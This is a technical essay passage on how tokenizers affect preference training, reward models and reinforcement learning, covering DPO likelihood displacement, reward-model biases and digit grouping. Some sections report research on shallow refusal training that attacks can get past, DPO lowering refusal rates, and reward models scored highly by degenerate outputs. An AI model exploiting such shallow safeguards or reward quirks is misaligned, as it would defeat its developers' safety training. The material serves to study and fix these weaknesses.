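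The analysis asks how one update on a pair changes the reward of some other response *ȳ* to a prompt *x̄*. It assumes fixed hidden states, so that only the scoring layer or the output table learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta c\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

with *c* now computed from that model's own scores. Only hidden states enter. If a new response has a hidden state more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's, its reward rises, even if it shares no token with either.

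For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over all pairs of positions in the old and new responses. Each term is an inner product of two hidden states, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. For token *ȳ_k* in the new response and token *y_l* in the preferred one, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - p(\bar y_k) - p'(y_l) + \sum_v p(v)\,p'(v),$$

where *p* is the model's next-token distribution at the position in the preferred response and *p′* its distribution at the position in the new one. (The subscript *l* is a position here.) When the tokens match, the coefficient is positive. When they differ but each would fit in the other's place, it is likely to be negative. Suppose that both distributions give "Sure" 40 percent and "Certainly" 30 percent, with the rest spread thinly over many tokens. For a preferred "Sure" and a new "Certainly", the coefficient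 is about 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.45. By itself, this term lowers the reward of "Certainly" because the rater liked "Sure". The rejected response contributes similar terms with the opposite sign, which may or may not make up for it.

Razin and colleagues also prove a sharper result for a simpler case. With fixed hidden states and one-token responses, an implicit reward model's accuracy stays at 0.5 on pairs of tokens that were absent from the training responses, however long it trains and however informative the hidden states are. The update above moves only the rows of tokens in the training pairs, so the scores of unseen tokens don't change. Their probabilities change only through the shared denominator of the softmax, and therefore by the same factor. Any two unseen tokens thus have equal implicit rewards, and a tie counts as half right. An explicit reward model in the same setting can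 rank unseen tokens correctly if the hidden states separate good responses from bad ones. The theorem also assumes that both kinds of model can fit the training pairs perfectly and that the learning rate is small enough.

Real training changes the hidden states and uses long responses, so the theorem doesn't directly describe it. To test whether the weakness persists, the researchers trained all the parameters of four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters each. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four preferred responses that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, then tested the reward models on paraphrases. The explicit and implicit reward models both scored perfectly on the original wording. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 1.0, while the implicit ones scored about 0.02.

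A score of 0.02 is much worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to rank nearly every paraphrased pair incorrectly. The theorem does not predict this, but negative coefficients could explain it. The experiment is also extreme, with only eight responses in the training data.

Larger tests gave more mixed results. Razin and colleagues trained six models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback, a general collection of chat preferences, or RewardMATH, a set of mathematics answers. The table gives average accuracy.

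| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Paraphrased, or translated into French or Spanish | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics answers | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit ones led by ten points, a result Razin and colleagues leave to future work to explain. Dependence on particular tokens is therefore one weakness of implicit reward models, but it doesn't imply that they generalize worse everywhere. None of these tests compares different tokenizations of the same text, so they provide only indirect evidence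 about tokenization.

Another of their experiments bears on whether a model must be able to produce an answer before preference training can help. They trained implicit reward models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. On new networks, the models picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time but generated no valid routes themselves. DPO can therefore teach a model to rank a right answer above a wrong one while leaving the right answer too improbable to appear. This is less of a concern for the strawberry pair, because "3" starts with a probability of 30 percent.

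### Likelihood displacement

DPO rewards only the gap between the two responses, and the gap can grow while both lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Others had already seen it, but often attributed it to long responses, many training examples or too small a model. Razin and colleagues produced it in OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B by training on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. The prompts were questions about whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs. An underscore marks a leading space.

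| Model | Pair | Probability of the preferred token | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | _Yes, _yes | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | _No | Yes, _Yes, _yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | _Yes, _yes | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, _No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, _yes, _Yes | |
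| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, _Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

The harmless shifts come partly from the vocabulary, which has a separate entry and output embedding for each of "Yes", "_Yes" and "yes". Readers treat these as the same word, but a loss that scores only "Yes" gives no credit for the other two. Someone reading Llama's answers might not notice that its preferred token had fallen from 99 to 3 percent.

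The shifts to opposites are more surprising because the update to the output rows favours the preferred token. Yuan and colleagues prove that in the one-token case, with fixed hidden states and probability spread evenly over a set of tokens, the preferred token always gains probability. But in real training the hidden state moves too, in the direction *w_a* − *w_b*, which changes the score of any token *u* in proportion to the inner product of *w_u* with that difference.

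A toy example shows how training a model to prefer one token over another can favour a third. Let each output embedding be a single number, with "Yes" at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. Each unit of movement lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The update to the output embeddings still favours "No", so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

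The same arithmetic could affect digits. If the output embeddings of "2", "3" and "4" lay in order along a line, training a model to prefer "3" to "2" would move the hidden state further towards "4" than towards "3". Real embeddings have thousands of components, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether this happens with digit pairs.

For longer responses, displacement also depends on the hidden states. Let *H_w* and *H_l* be the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues define a similarity score, CHES, as

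$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Models trained on higher-scoring groups always lost more probability on preferred responses, while those trained on low-scoring groups gained it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict displacement. This seems at odds with the GPT-2 results, where adding identical words to both responses made displacement worse, possibly because few UltraFeedback pairs are as nearly identical as those sentiment labels.

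In safety training, displacement can make a model refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as better, and trained it with DPO. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Both answers were refusals in more than 70 percent of the pairs, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the probability went to harmful answers. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

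Filtering out preference pairs with high CHES scores is a poor remedy for errors caused by the tokenizer. Two responses with identical hidden states score zero, which is the highest possible score when the responses' summed hidden states have the same norm. The filter would therefore tend to discard pairs whose responses differ by one digit or a few letters, which provide the most specific correction.

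Later work has looked for ways to keep such pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that training differently on difficult pairs works better than several fixes to the DPO loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses ambiguous pairs as comparisons to guide the search for better parameters, without training on them directly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for other penalties for straying from the reference model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the problem, which it finds concentrated on outlier tokens, to DPO's unnormalized implicit reward.

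Razin and colleagues count displacement only when preferred responses end up less likely than they began, so a falling curve isn't always displacement in the original sense. *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, found that the implicit reward of preferred responses rose under DPO and then fell to about +2, while that of rejected responses fell to −25. Because their reward was still positive, the preferred responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

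### Summing and averaging over tokens

DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) objects that the formula gives every token the same weight, regardless of its importance. The formula also makes training depend on how many tokens the tokenizer uses for a given text.

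Suppose one tokenizer encodes a name as a single token and another as eight, and that each token contributes a gradient of length 1. If the eight gradients point the same way, their sum has length 8. If they are at right angles to each other, it has length √8, about 2.8. The finer split usually produces a larger total gradient at the start of training, unless the gradients largely cancel out.

The DPO gradient shrinks as the gap between the summed log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses grows. With β at 0.1, the predicted preference for the chosen response reaches 73 percent when this gap is 10. If only one token differs and nothing else changes, reaching that gap requires the ratio between the probabilities of the two competing tokens to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the gap is spread evenly over ten tokens, each needs only a factor of e, about 2.7. A single-token difference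 therefore requires one very large change, whereas a long rejected response can produce the same gap through many small changes, some of them on tokens unrelated to the mistake.

Some preference-training methods, such as SimPO, divide the sum of a response's token log-probabilities by the number of tokens. This keeps the scale of the total from growing with length, but it gives each token less weight in a longer response. A decisive digit has 1/8 of the weight in an 8-token response and 1/200 in a 200-token response. If another tokenizer needs twice as many tokens for the same text, the weight of each token halves.

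Averaging also prevents the tokens in a shared beginning from cancelling exactly. If the preferred response has 13 tokens and the rejected one has 15, each shared token at the start has a net weight of 1/13 − 1/15, or about 0.01. This is 13 percent of the weight each token gets in the preferred response's average, and its sign depends only on which response is shorter. A misspelled name that the tokenizer splits into two extra tokens would be enough to cause this difference in length.

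Token count also affects displacement. Razin and colleagues found in 2024 that pairs with high CHES scores often had a rejected response longer than the preferred one, because hidden states from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product. If all hidden states were the same unit vector, the score would reduce to *n_w*(*n_l* − *n_w*), where *n_w* and *n_l* are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and rejected responses. A pair with three preferred tokens and five rejected ones would then score 6, and the reverse would score −10. Other things being equal, a wrong answer that splits into more tokens than the right one should therefore carry a higher risk of displacement.

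Output lengths can vary widely in practice. Fodeh and colleagues trained models to extract labelled records from medical messages and scientific abstracts, and the outputs for the messages ranged from 35 to 1,140 tokens. Averaging over tokens instead of summing raised the score for finding the right passage from 85.3 to 86.4 on the messages and from 85.0 to 85.6 on the abstracts, but slightly lowered the score for linking mentions of the same thing. The training update depends on the tokenizer under both methods, and this matters most for languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

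### Losses that weight tokens differently

An obvious response is to give more weight to the tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Fodeh and colleagues could identify these in advance in the extraction task because its fixed format separates labels and links from brackets and field names. The decisive tokens made up about 20 percent of the output for the medical messages and 13 percent for the abstracts. Once the preferred and rejected outputs differ, even identical brackets have different contexts, so their gradients may not cancel, and ordinary DPO uses part of each update on them.

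TAB-PO adds an SFT-like term for preferred tokens to which the model gives too little probability. It improved the measures of labelling and linking by 11.6 percent relative to SFT, and the added term accounted for most of the improvement. Lowering the term's probability threshold from the usual 0.87 to 0.25, so that it applied to fewer tokens, cut scores on the medical messages by an average of 18 points. Explicit weights for the decisive tokens added at most 1.5 points on any measure. This suggests that protecting the probability of correct tokens may matter more than redistributing the preference signal, at least for structured output.

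In free text, a developer rarely knows which tokens are decisive, so other methods estimate weights from the model's own probabilities. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this to limit the damage from wrong preference labels. It ranks all token probabilities in a batch and compares the ranks of the preferred and rejected tokens at each position. If the rejected token ranks far higher, it treats the label as possibly wrong and reduces the weight.

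PORT improved results on noisy data, but it may weaken the correction of tokenization-related errors. A model that confidently answers "2" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry" gives the rejected digit a high probability and the preferred one a low probability. PORT would probably handle the correct label as likely noise and weaken the update to the digit. It also compares tokens by position, so if the tokenizer splits a wrong name into more pieces than the right one, every later comparison is between unrelated tokens.

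*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) looks only at the rejected response and penalises tokens whose probability has risen unusually far above the reference model's. The method reached 67.5 percent accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems and also beat DPO on general chat. But because it flags tokens by how much training has changed their probability, it would not flag a wrong digit that the reference model already favoured.

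### Refusals and the first tokens

Safety training is the clearest example of training that concentrates on a few tokens. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma at each token position of harmful answers. The two versions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The trained models nearly always opened a refusal with the same few words, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable". Base models also usually went on to refuse when given such words as the start of their answer, so making these words more likely is enough to make a model look much safer.

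The sequences in the training data are part of the explanation. People who write example refusals put them at the start, so SFT data rarely contain examples of stopping halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, once the model reliably begins with a refusal, it almost never samples the later tokens of a harmful response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) claims more broadly that SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO all concentrate gradients on early positions because early tokens influence everything after them.

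Changes to the training procedure can make the effect reach deeper into the response, so the loss probably isn't the only cause. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 further on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. The resulting model differed from the base model well into the response and resisted several kinds of attack much better, with only a small loss of general quality. Limiting how much later fine-tuning could change the first few tokens also helped preserve refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models with DPO in stages. Its measure of how strongly the model suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

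The concentration on early tokens that Qi and colleagues described also appears in newer models. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its method for finding safety-related tokens picks out only words such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" when applied to one-token responses. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) also uses a small set of tokens, the 50 on which the safety-trained and base models differ most. *ShallowDefend* (2026) leaves this concentration in place and trains the model to begin its response with an assessment of the request, followed by a decision that controls the rest of the response.

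The hidden states, however, hold more safety information than the output shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful responses. A linear classifier could detect the harmful content from the hidden states at those tokens, and the signal grew stronger the further the response had gone. The signal was much weaker at the last ordinary token before them.

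## What the reward signal can and cannot detect

A preference loss can push a model towards the right answer only if something has first marked that answer as better. Suppose a user asks for the sum of 8492079913 and 1310465278. One response gives the right total, 9802545191, and another drops a carry and gives 9802544191. A person comparing them reads digits, but a reward model built on Llama 3 receives tokens. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so the right total becomes 980, 254, 519, 1 and the wrong one becomes 980, 254, 419, 1. The training update also works on tokens, which aren't always the ones the model generated.

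### Raters

The wrong digit is visible, and a rater with a calculator could find it in seconds. There seems to be no direct measurement of how often raters check digits or count letters, but we can calculate how many would have to check for the reward signal to detect such errors.

Suppose 20 percent of raters check the sum and pick the right total, while the rest choose by style. If style favours neither response, the right total still wins 60 percent of comparisons. If the wrong total has a neater layout, which 70 percent of the non-checkers prefer, the right total wins 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44 percent, and training favours the error. About 29 percent of raters would have to check the sum to reverse this. Over a large dataset, right and wrong totals are probably laid out neatly about equally often, so raters who don't check mostly weaken the signal.

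Raters can't see some differences, however carefully they read. The Cyrillic letter "е" looks like the Latin one but has a different character code, so a Latin-alphabet surname containing it looks correct but fails in a database search. Raters also can't see how the model split its output, because the tokenizer joins the tokens into text before they read it.

### Reward models

An explicit reward model starts with what its base model has learned about the characters inside each token, which may be very little. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested language models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on letter counting and found accuracy close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models gave nearly the same count every time, typically 1. Developers build many open reward models on Llama and Gemma, but the study did not test any reward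 models.

Judging an answer can be easier than producing one. Razin and colleagues' models, for example, could recognize Hamiltonian cycles but not generate them. This advantage may disappear when the task involves letters. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that Gemma2-9B correctly spelled out 97.4 percent of 814 English words that are single tokens, yet had trouble verifying whether a given letter was in a word. A reward model's task is closer to verifying than to spelling. It normally computes its score in one pass, so it can't write the letters out first, although it can use them if the response spells the word.

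*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered mathematics questions while keeping the solutions, and changing the numerical values shifted reward models' scores more than shuffling or truncating the question did. A model can detect this mismatch by comparing the numbers in the question with those in the solution. But to find that 419 should be 519, it has to calculate the sum, with the same awkward digit groups that Zheng and colleagues found responsible for about half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's errors on such problems.

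*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) offers indirect evidence on whether models notice bad arithmetic. It had language models continue partial solutions that contained a planted mathematical error. Accuracy fell by 18 percent on average, but by only 7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 3 percent for Qwen3 235B. A judge told to look for mistakes might do better, since these models were finishing solutions, not grading them. A larger base model probably helps too.

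*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of surface changes. It altered the items of a standard reward-model benchmark in 28 ways and tested ten reward models. Each item has a better and a worse response, so guessing scores 50 percent. The table shows accuracy before and after four of the changes for three models from the developer Skywork.

| Change | Llama 8B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B |
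|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 85 → 82 | 93 → 92 |
| A random letter replaced in 30% of words | 91 → 85 | 83 → 64 | 92 → 89 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90 → 59 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |

The first three changes affect both responses alike, so the ranking should stay the same. Extra spaces alter the tokens around every punctuation mark, but they made little difference to any of the ten models, so changing the tokens doesn't by itself disrupt a reward model. Lookalike letters, which a human reader would not notice, lowered accuracy nearly to chance. The tokenizer is only part of the reason, because the characters themselves also changed and such text is rare in training data.

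The last row is the most relevant to the ten-digit sum. In the original benchmark, the right answer to a mathematics problem always appears in a LaTeX box and the wrong one under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the smallest Skywork model's score by 22 points, so some of its apparent skill at telling right numbers from wrong ones came from recognizing the layout. The swap did not lower the score of another model, from InternLM.

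Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, which reduced the average loss on reasoning items from 20.7 to 15.8 points. This training addresses models that react to changes they should ignore. A model that overlooks a wrong digit has the opposite problem, and learning to ignore small changes could conceivably make that worse. *RightDiff* (2026) evaluates reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark better suited to this concern, which targets both insensitivity to subtle differences in content and bias towards a polished style.

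The tokenizer can also distort the reward. Some methods give every token its own reward, and *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) shows a model of this kind assigning high rewards to some pieces of a word and not to others. Other methods use a language model as a judge that writes its score as text. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that "3.8" is three tokens, so the probability of the first digit is a poor guide to the score. If a judge's probability were split between 3.9 and 4.0, the first digit would be split between 3 and 4, making a difference of 0.1 look like a full point. Rounding to whole numbers avoids this but gives 3.6 and 4.4 the same score. The paper instead has the judge choose a whole number, then averages all the possible choices, weighted by their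 probabilities.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Researchers can measure exhaustively how reward models value individual tokens. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma 2 or Llama 3. They scored every token in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as a response to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

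Two models from the same developer ranked words differently. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first, with a score of 4.56, followed by "felicity", and put slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based one put "freedom" first, with 3.36, and gave its lowest scores mainly to code fragments. The lowest was ".assertFalse", at −11.4, followed by "homosexuals", at −11.3. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups score badly because they occur so often in the rejected examples of safety data. If so, the score reflects where a word appeared in training more than what it means in the answer.

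The published rankings are partly reassuring about tokenization, because the versions of a word with and without a leading space get identical or nearly identical scores. These reward models treat the two as the same word, whereas the DPO experiments on "Yes" moved probability between such variants. Capitalization made more difference. The Llama-based model scored "LOVE" at 3.25 and "love" at 2.28, which corresponds to a 73 percent chance of preferring "LOVE" under the Bradley-Terry model.

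The reward models also gave common words higher scores. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest thing", two for "best thing" and eight for "worst thing". A reward model with this bias might prefer a common misspelling to a rare but correct surname, though the study didn't test names.

The team couldn't search longer responses exhaustively, so it used an optimization method to look for high scores. For the Gemma-based model, this method found a three-token answer made up of Markdown asterisks, "LIFE" and a full stop. It scored 9.4, more than twice the best single token's score. Training a language model against this reward would encourage it to add asterisks. The penalty for straying is meant to limit this sort of drift.

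None of this shows whether a reward model has learned which letters a token contains. The same method could easily test that by checking whether "3" scores higher than the other digits as an answer to "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" No published study appears to have done this.

In the follow-up *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and autonomy higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few thousand steps and then stopped closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Another developer's models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although they were trained with a method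 that deliberately preserved more of the base model.

The comparison covered only words that are single tokens in both vocabularies, so differences in how the tokenizers split words can't explain the gap. The gap is evidence that reward models keep much of what their base models learned, even on subjects that preference data cover well. Ordinary preference data contain far less information about the letters in a word than about love and freedom, so weaknesses in spelling knowledge may be at least as persistent.

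### The goblin habit

A reward can favour particular words without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in its own models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words clustered in responses to users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Those responses made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest.

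To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs that contained the words with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the goblin versions higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. The habit then spread beyond that style, with mentions rising during training by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. Model outputs containing the words also ended up in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it also needed an instruction in its prompt.

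OpenAI doesn't blame the tokenizer for the goblin habit, and nothing in its account suggests that it should. Users and employees noticed the habit because goblins are conspicuous; no failed evaluation or spike in a training metric revealed it. If a reward slightly favoured a familiar surname over a rare one, the resulting errors would be much harder to spot. OpenAI's comparison would work for that problem too, by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in the spelling of a name and checking which version gets the higher reward.

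### Updates on tokens the model never chose

Even an accurate reward can go to the wrong tokens. In reinforcement learning for agents, which use tools such as search engines to carry out tasks over many steps, the model usually exchanges text with the surrounding software. If the trainer stores only that text, it has to tokenize it again before computing the update. *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post by Microsoft's Agent Lightning team and the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes how a model may write "HAVING" as H + AVING while the tokenizer encodes the same word as HAV + ING.

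Suppose a model with the vocabulary from the BPE example generates "lowest" as low + es + t and receives an above-average reward. After "low", it had assigned a probability of 0.1 to "es" and 0.6 to the canonical token "est". An update on the sampled tokens would raise the score of "es" with a weight of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the trainer encodes the text again, it gets low + est, so the update raises the score of "est" with a weight of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the score of "es" with a weight of 0.1. The sampled token "es" becomes less likely even though the answer was good. After a bad answer, the signs reverse, and the update penalizes "est", which the model never generated.

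Tool calls cause a more serious loss. The software parses the model's call into an object and later writes it back out as text. According to vLLM, some parsers repair malformed calls. The trainer then receives a valid call where the model wrote a broken one, so training never penalizes the mistake.

The basic remedy is to keep the original tokens or, as Gallouédec and Rasul (2026) put it, "Never re-encode what you decoded." vLLM added an option to return these tokens with the text, and *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes them through the entire training process. *Polar* (2026) copies them from the model's output and excludes all other tokens from the loss.

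*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the rule is harder to follow over several turns. The agent software often builds the next prompt from text, so the model reads a re-encoded version of its earlier answer. Some training systems put the original tokens back, but they then score the next response as if it followed a prompt the model never received. Agent Lightning v1.0 starts a new training sample wherever the tokens stop matching.

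This creates another problem, because reinforcement learning commonly compares each reward with the average for the same prompt, and one attempt can now count several times in that average. Suppose a successful attempt with reward 1 splits into three samples, while a failed attempt with reward 0 stays whole. The average over attempts is 1/2, but the average over samples is 3/4. Using the average over samples halves the credit for each successful sample, from 0.5 to 0.25, and increases the penalty for the failure from 0.5 to 0.75. He and colleagues recommend averaging over attempts, so that the credit doesn't depend on how an attempt happened to be tokenized.

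It is less clear how much the mismatch harms training. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on three-digit addition and split about one token in 25 into two, leaving the text unchanged. This moved the update 0.56 times as far as switching to a different batch of responses did. They also prove, for a simplified model, that reweighting the update cannot in general undo the effect, which supports keeping the original tokens rather than correcting for the change afterwards.

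When ordinary model outputs were encoded again, at most 0.08 percent of the tokens changed. In 18 paired training runs on school mathematics with a tenth of the tokens split, the model trained on its original tokens finished ahead 14 times, by an average of 1.6 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.2 to 3.8). For single answers, the mismatch between original and re-encoded tokens is probably too rare to matter much. Agents are more exposed, since none of the nine tool calls that Dong and Qin converted and wrote out again matched its original text.

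### When a program checks the answer

Arithmetic and spelling, where the tokenizer causes much of its harm, are among the easiest things to verify. A program that compares the incorrect total 9802544191 with the correct one returns a zero every time, however neat the layout, and one line of code can count the r's in "strawberry". These checks work on digits and characters, so the model's tokenizer does not affect the result. A rare surname is harder to check because the program needs a trusted list, and there is no simple check for whether a paragraph of Malayalam reads naturally.

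The reward usually applies to the whole response. In the simplest methods, every token gets the same credit or blame, so the update penalizes the correct token "980" in a wrong total as much as the incorrect "419". This tends to even out over many samples, because "980" also appears in the right answers. However, a check on the final answer also rewards a correct total reached through faulty steps. Process reward models address this by scoring each step. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they make arithmetic substantially more reliable than rewards for final answers alone. But they are usually language models themselves, so they can reintroduce the blind spots that the checking program avoided.

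A check also can't supply an answer the model never produces, so when all sixteen responses to a prompt are wrong, the update has nothing to reinforce. The same is true when all sixteen are right, as Dong and Qin note, because every reward then equals the average. If only one is right, it gets a credit of 1 − 1/16, about 0.94, and each of the others gets a penalty of about 0.06. This signal is strong but rare when the model seldom finds the answer.

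Learning is also expected to start slowly when the model rarely gives the right answer. If a single adjustable score determines the probability *p* of the right answer, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that score is *p*(1 − *p*). At 30 percent, the assumed starting point for "3" in the strawberry example, the slope is 0.21. At 0.2 percent it is 0.002, so learning starts about a hundred times more slowly.

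Partial credit can help where the program can measure how wrong an answer is. If the reward is the share of correct digits, 9802544191 scores 0.9 and a worse guess perhaps 0.3, so the model can still learn from the differences among sixteen wrong totals. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the gap between 0.9 and 1 has to be large enough for the model to learn to get the last digit right. Where no such measure exists, someone first has to put correct answers into the SFT examples or preference pairs, so that the model produces them often enough to be rewarded.

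## Numbers and arithmetic

A model has to produce a sum in the pieces its tokenizer provides, while a program that checks the sum reads digits. Developers choose those pieces by an explicit rule more often for numbers than for any other kind of text, and the choice measurably affects accuracy.

### How tokenizers cut numbers

Early BPE tokenizers treated digits like letters and merged whichever strings were frequent. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) reports that GPT-3's vocabulary has a token for 710 but not for 711, and that four-digit numbers split in several different ways. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* gives the example of 12345 as a single token and 12346 as 123 + 46, which leaves two consecutive numbers with no token in common.

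Most developers have since replaced these accidents with a fixed rule. Some make every digit a token. Others give a token to each of the 1,110 strings of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three, usually from the left. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen models as using the single-digit rule, and gpt-oss and the newer Llama models as using the three-digit rule. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean-focused model that uses single digits to keep numbers consistent. OpenAI seems to have kept its rule for years, because token counts for GPT-5.6 exactly matched those of the o200k tokenizer in a test by the software company PlayCode.

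| Rule | 8492079913 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8 4 9 2 0 7 9 9 1 3 | Qwen3, Gemma 4, Solar Open |
| Threes from the left | 849 207 991 3 | Llama 3, GPT-4o, gpt-oss |
| Threes from the right | 8 492 079 913 | Trinity Large |

Grouping digits from the right is rarer. It is also slightly harder to program because the tokenizer has to find the end of a number before splitting it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers' first version took minutes on single documents with very long strings of digits. They rewrote it in three stages and capped each run at 510 digits.

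### One addition under two groupings

Zheng and colleagues' arithmetic test includes the problem 8492079913 + 4877278482. The sum, 13369358395, has one more digit than either number being added.

| | Threes from the left | Threes from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 849 207 991 3 | 8 492 079 913 |
| Second number | 487 727 848 2 | 4 877 278 482 |
| Total | 133 693 583 95 | 13 369 358 395 |

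When digits are grouped in threes from the right, the sum works like school addition with three-digit columns. 913 + 482 is 1395, so the last group is 395 and 1 carries over. 079 + 278 + 1 is 358, with no carry. 492 + 877 is 1369, which gives 369 and another carry, and 8 + 4 + 1 is 13. Each token of the total depends on the two tokens above it and any carry from the column to its right.

The same procedure on the left-hand groups gives 5, then 839 with a carry, then 935, then 1336. Joined together, 1336 935 839 5 is the right number, but the tokenizer splits the total in different places. Its second token, 693, combines the 6 from 1336 with the 93 from 935, and the later tokens also straddle two columns. This happens because a group's place value depends on the length of the whole number. The first group represents tens of millions in a ten-digit number and hundreds of millions in an eleven-digit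 number. If the digits are grouped from the right instead, the last group is always units and the one before it always thousands.

Grouping digits from the left does no harm when all the numbers, including the total, have the same length. In 8492079913 + 1310465278 = 9802545191, the first groups are 849, 131 and 980, which line up. Whether digits are grouped from the left or the right, a model still writes the total from the left, so it has to produce the first group before any of the groups that determine the carry.

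### The comma experiment

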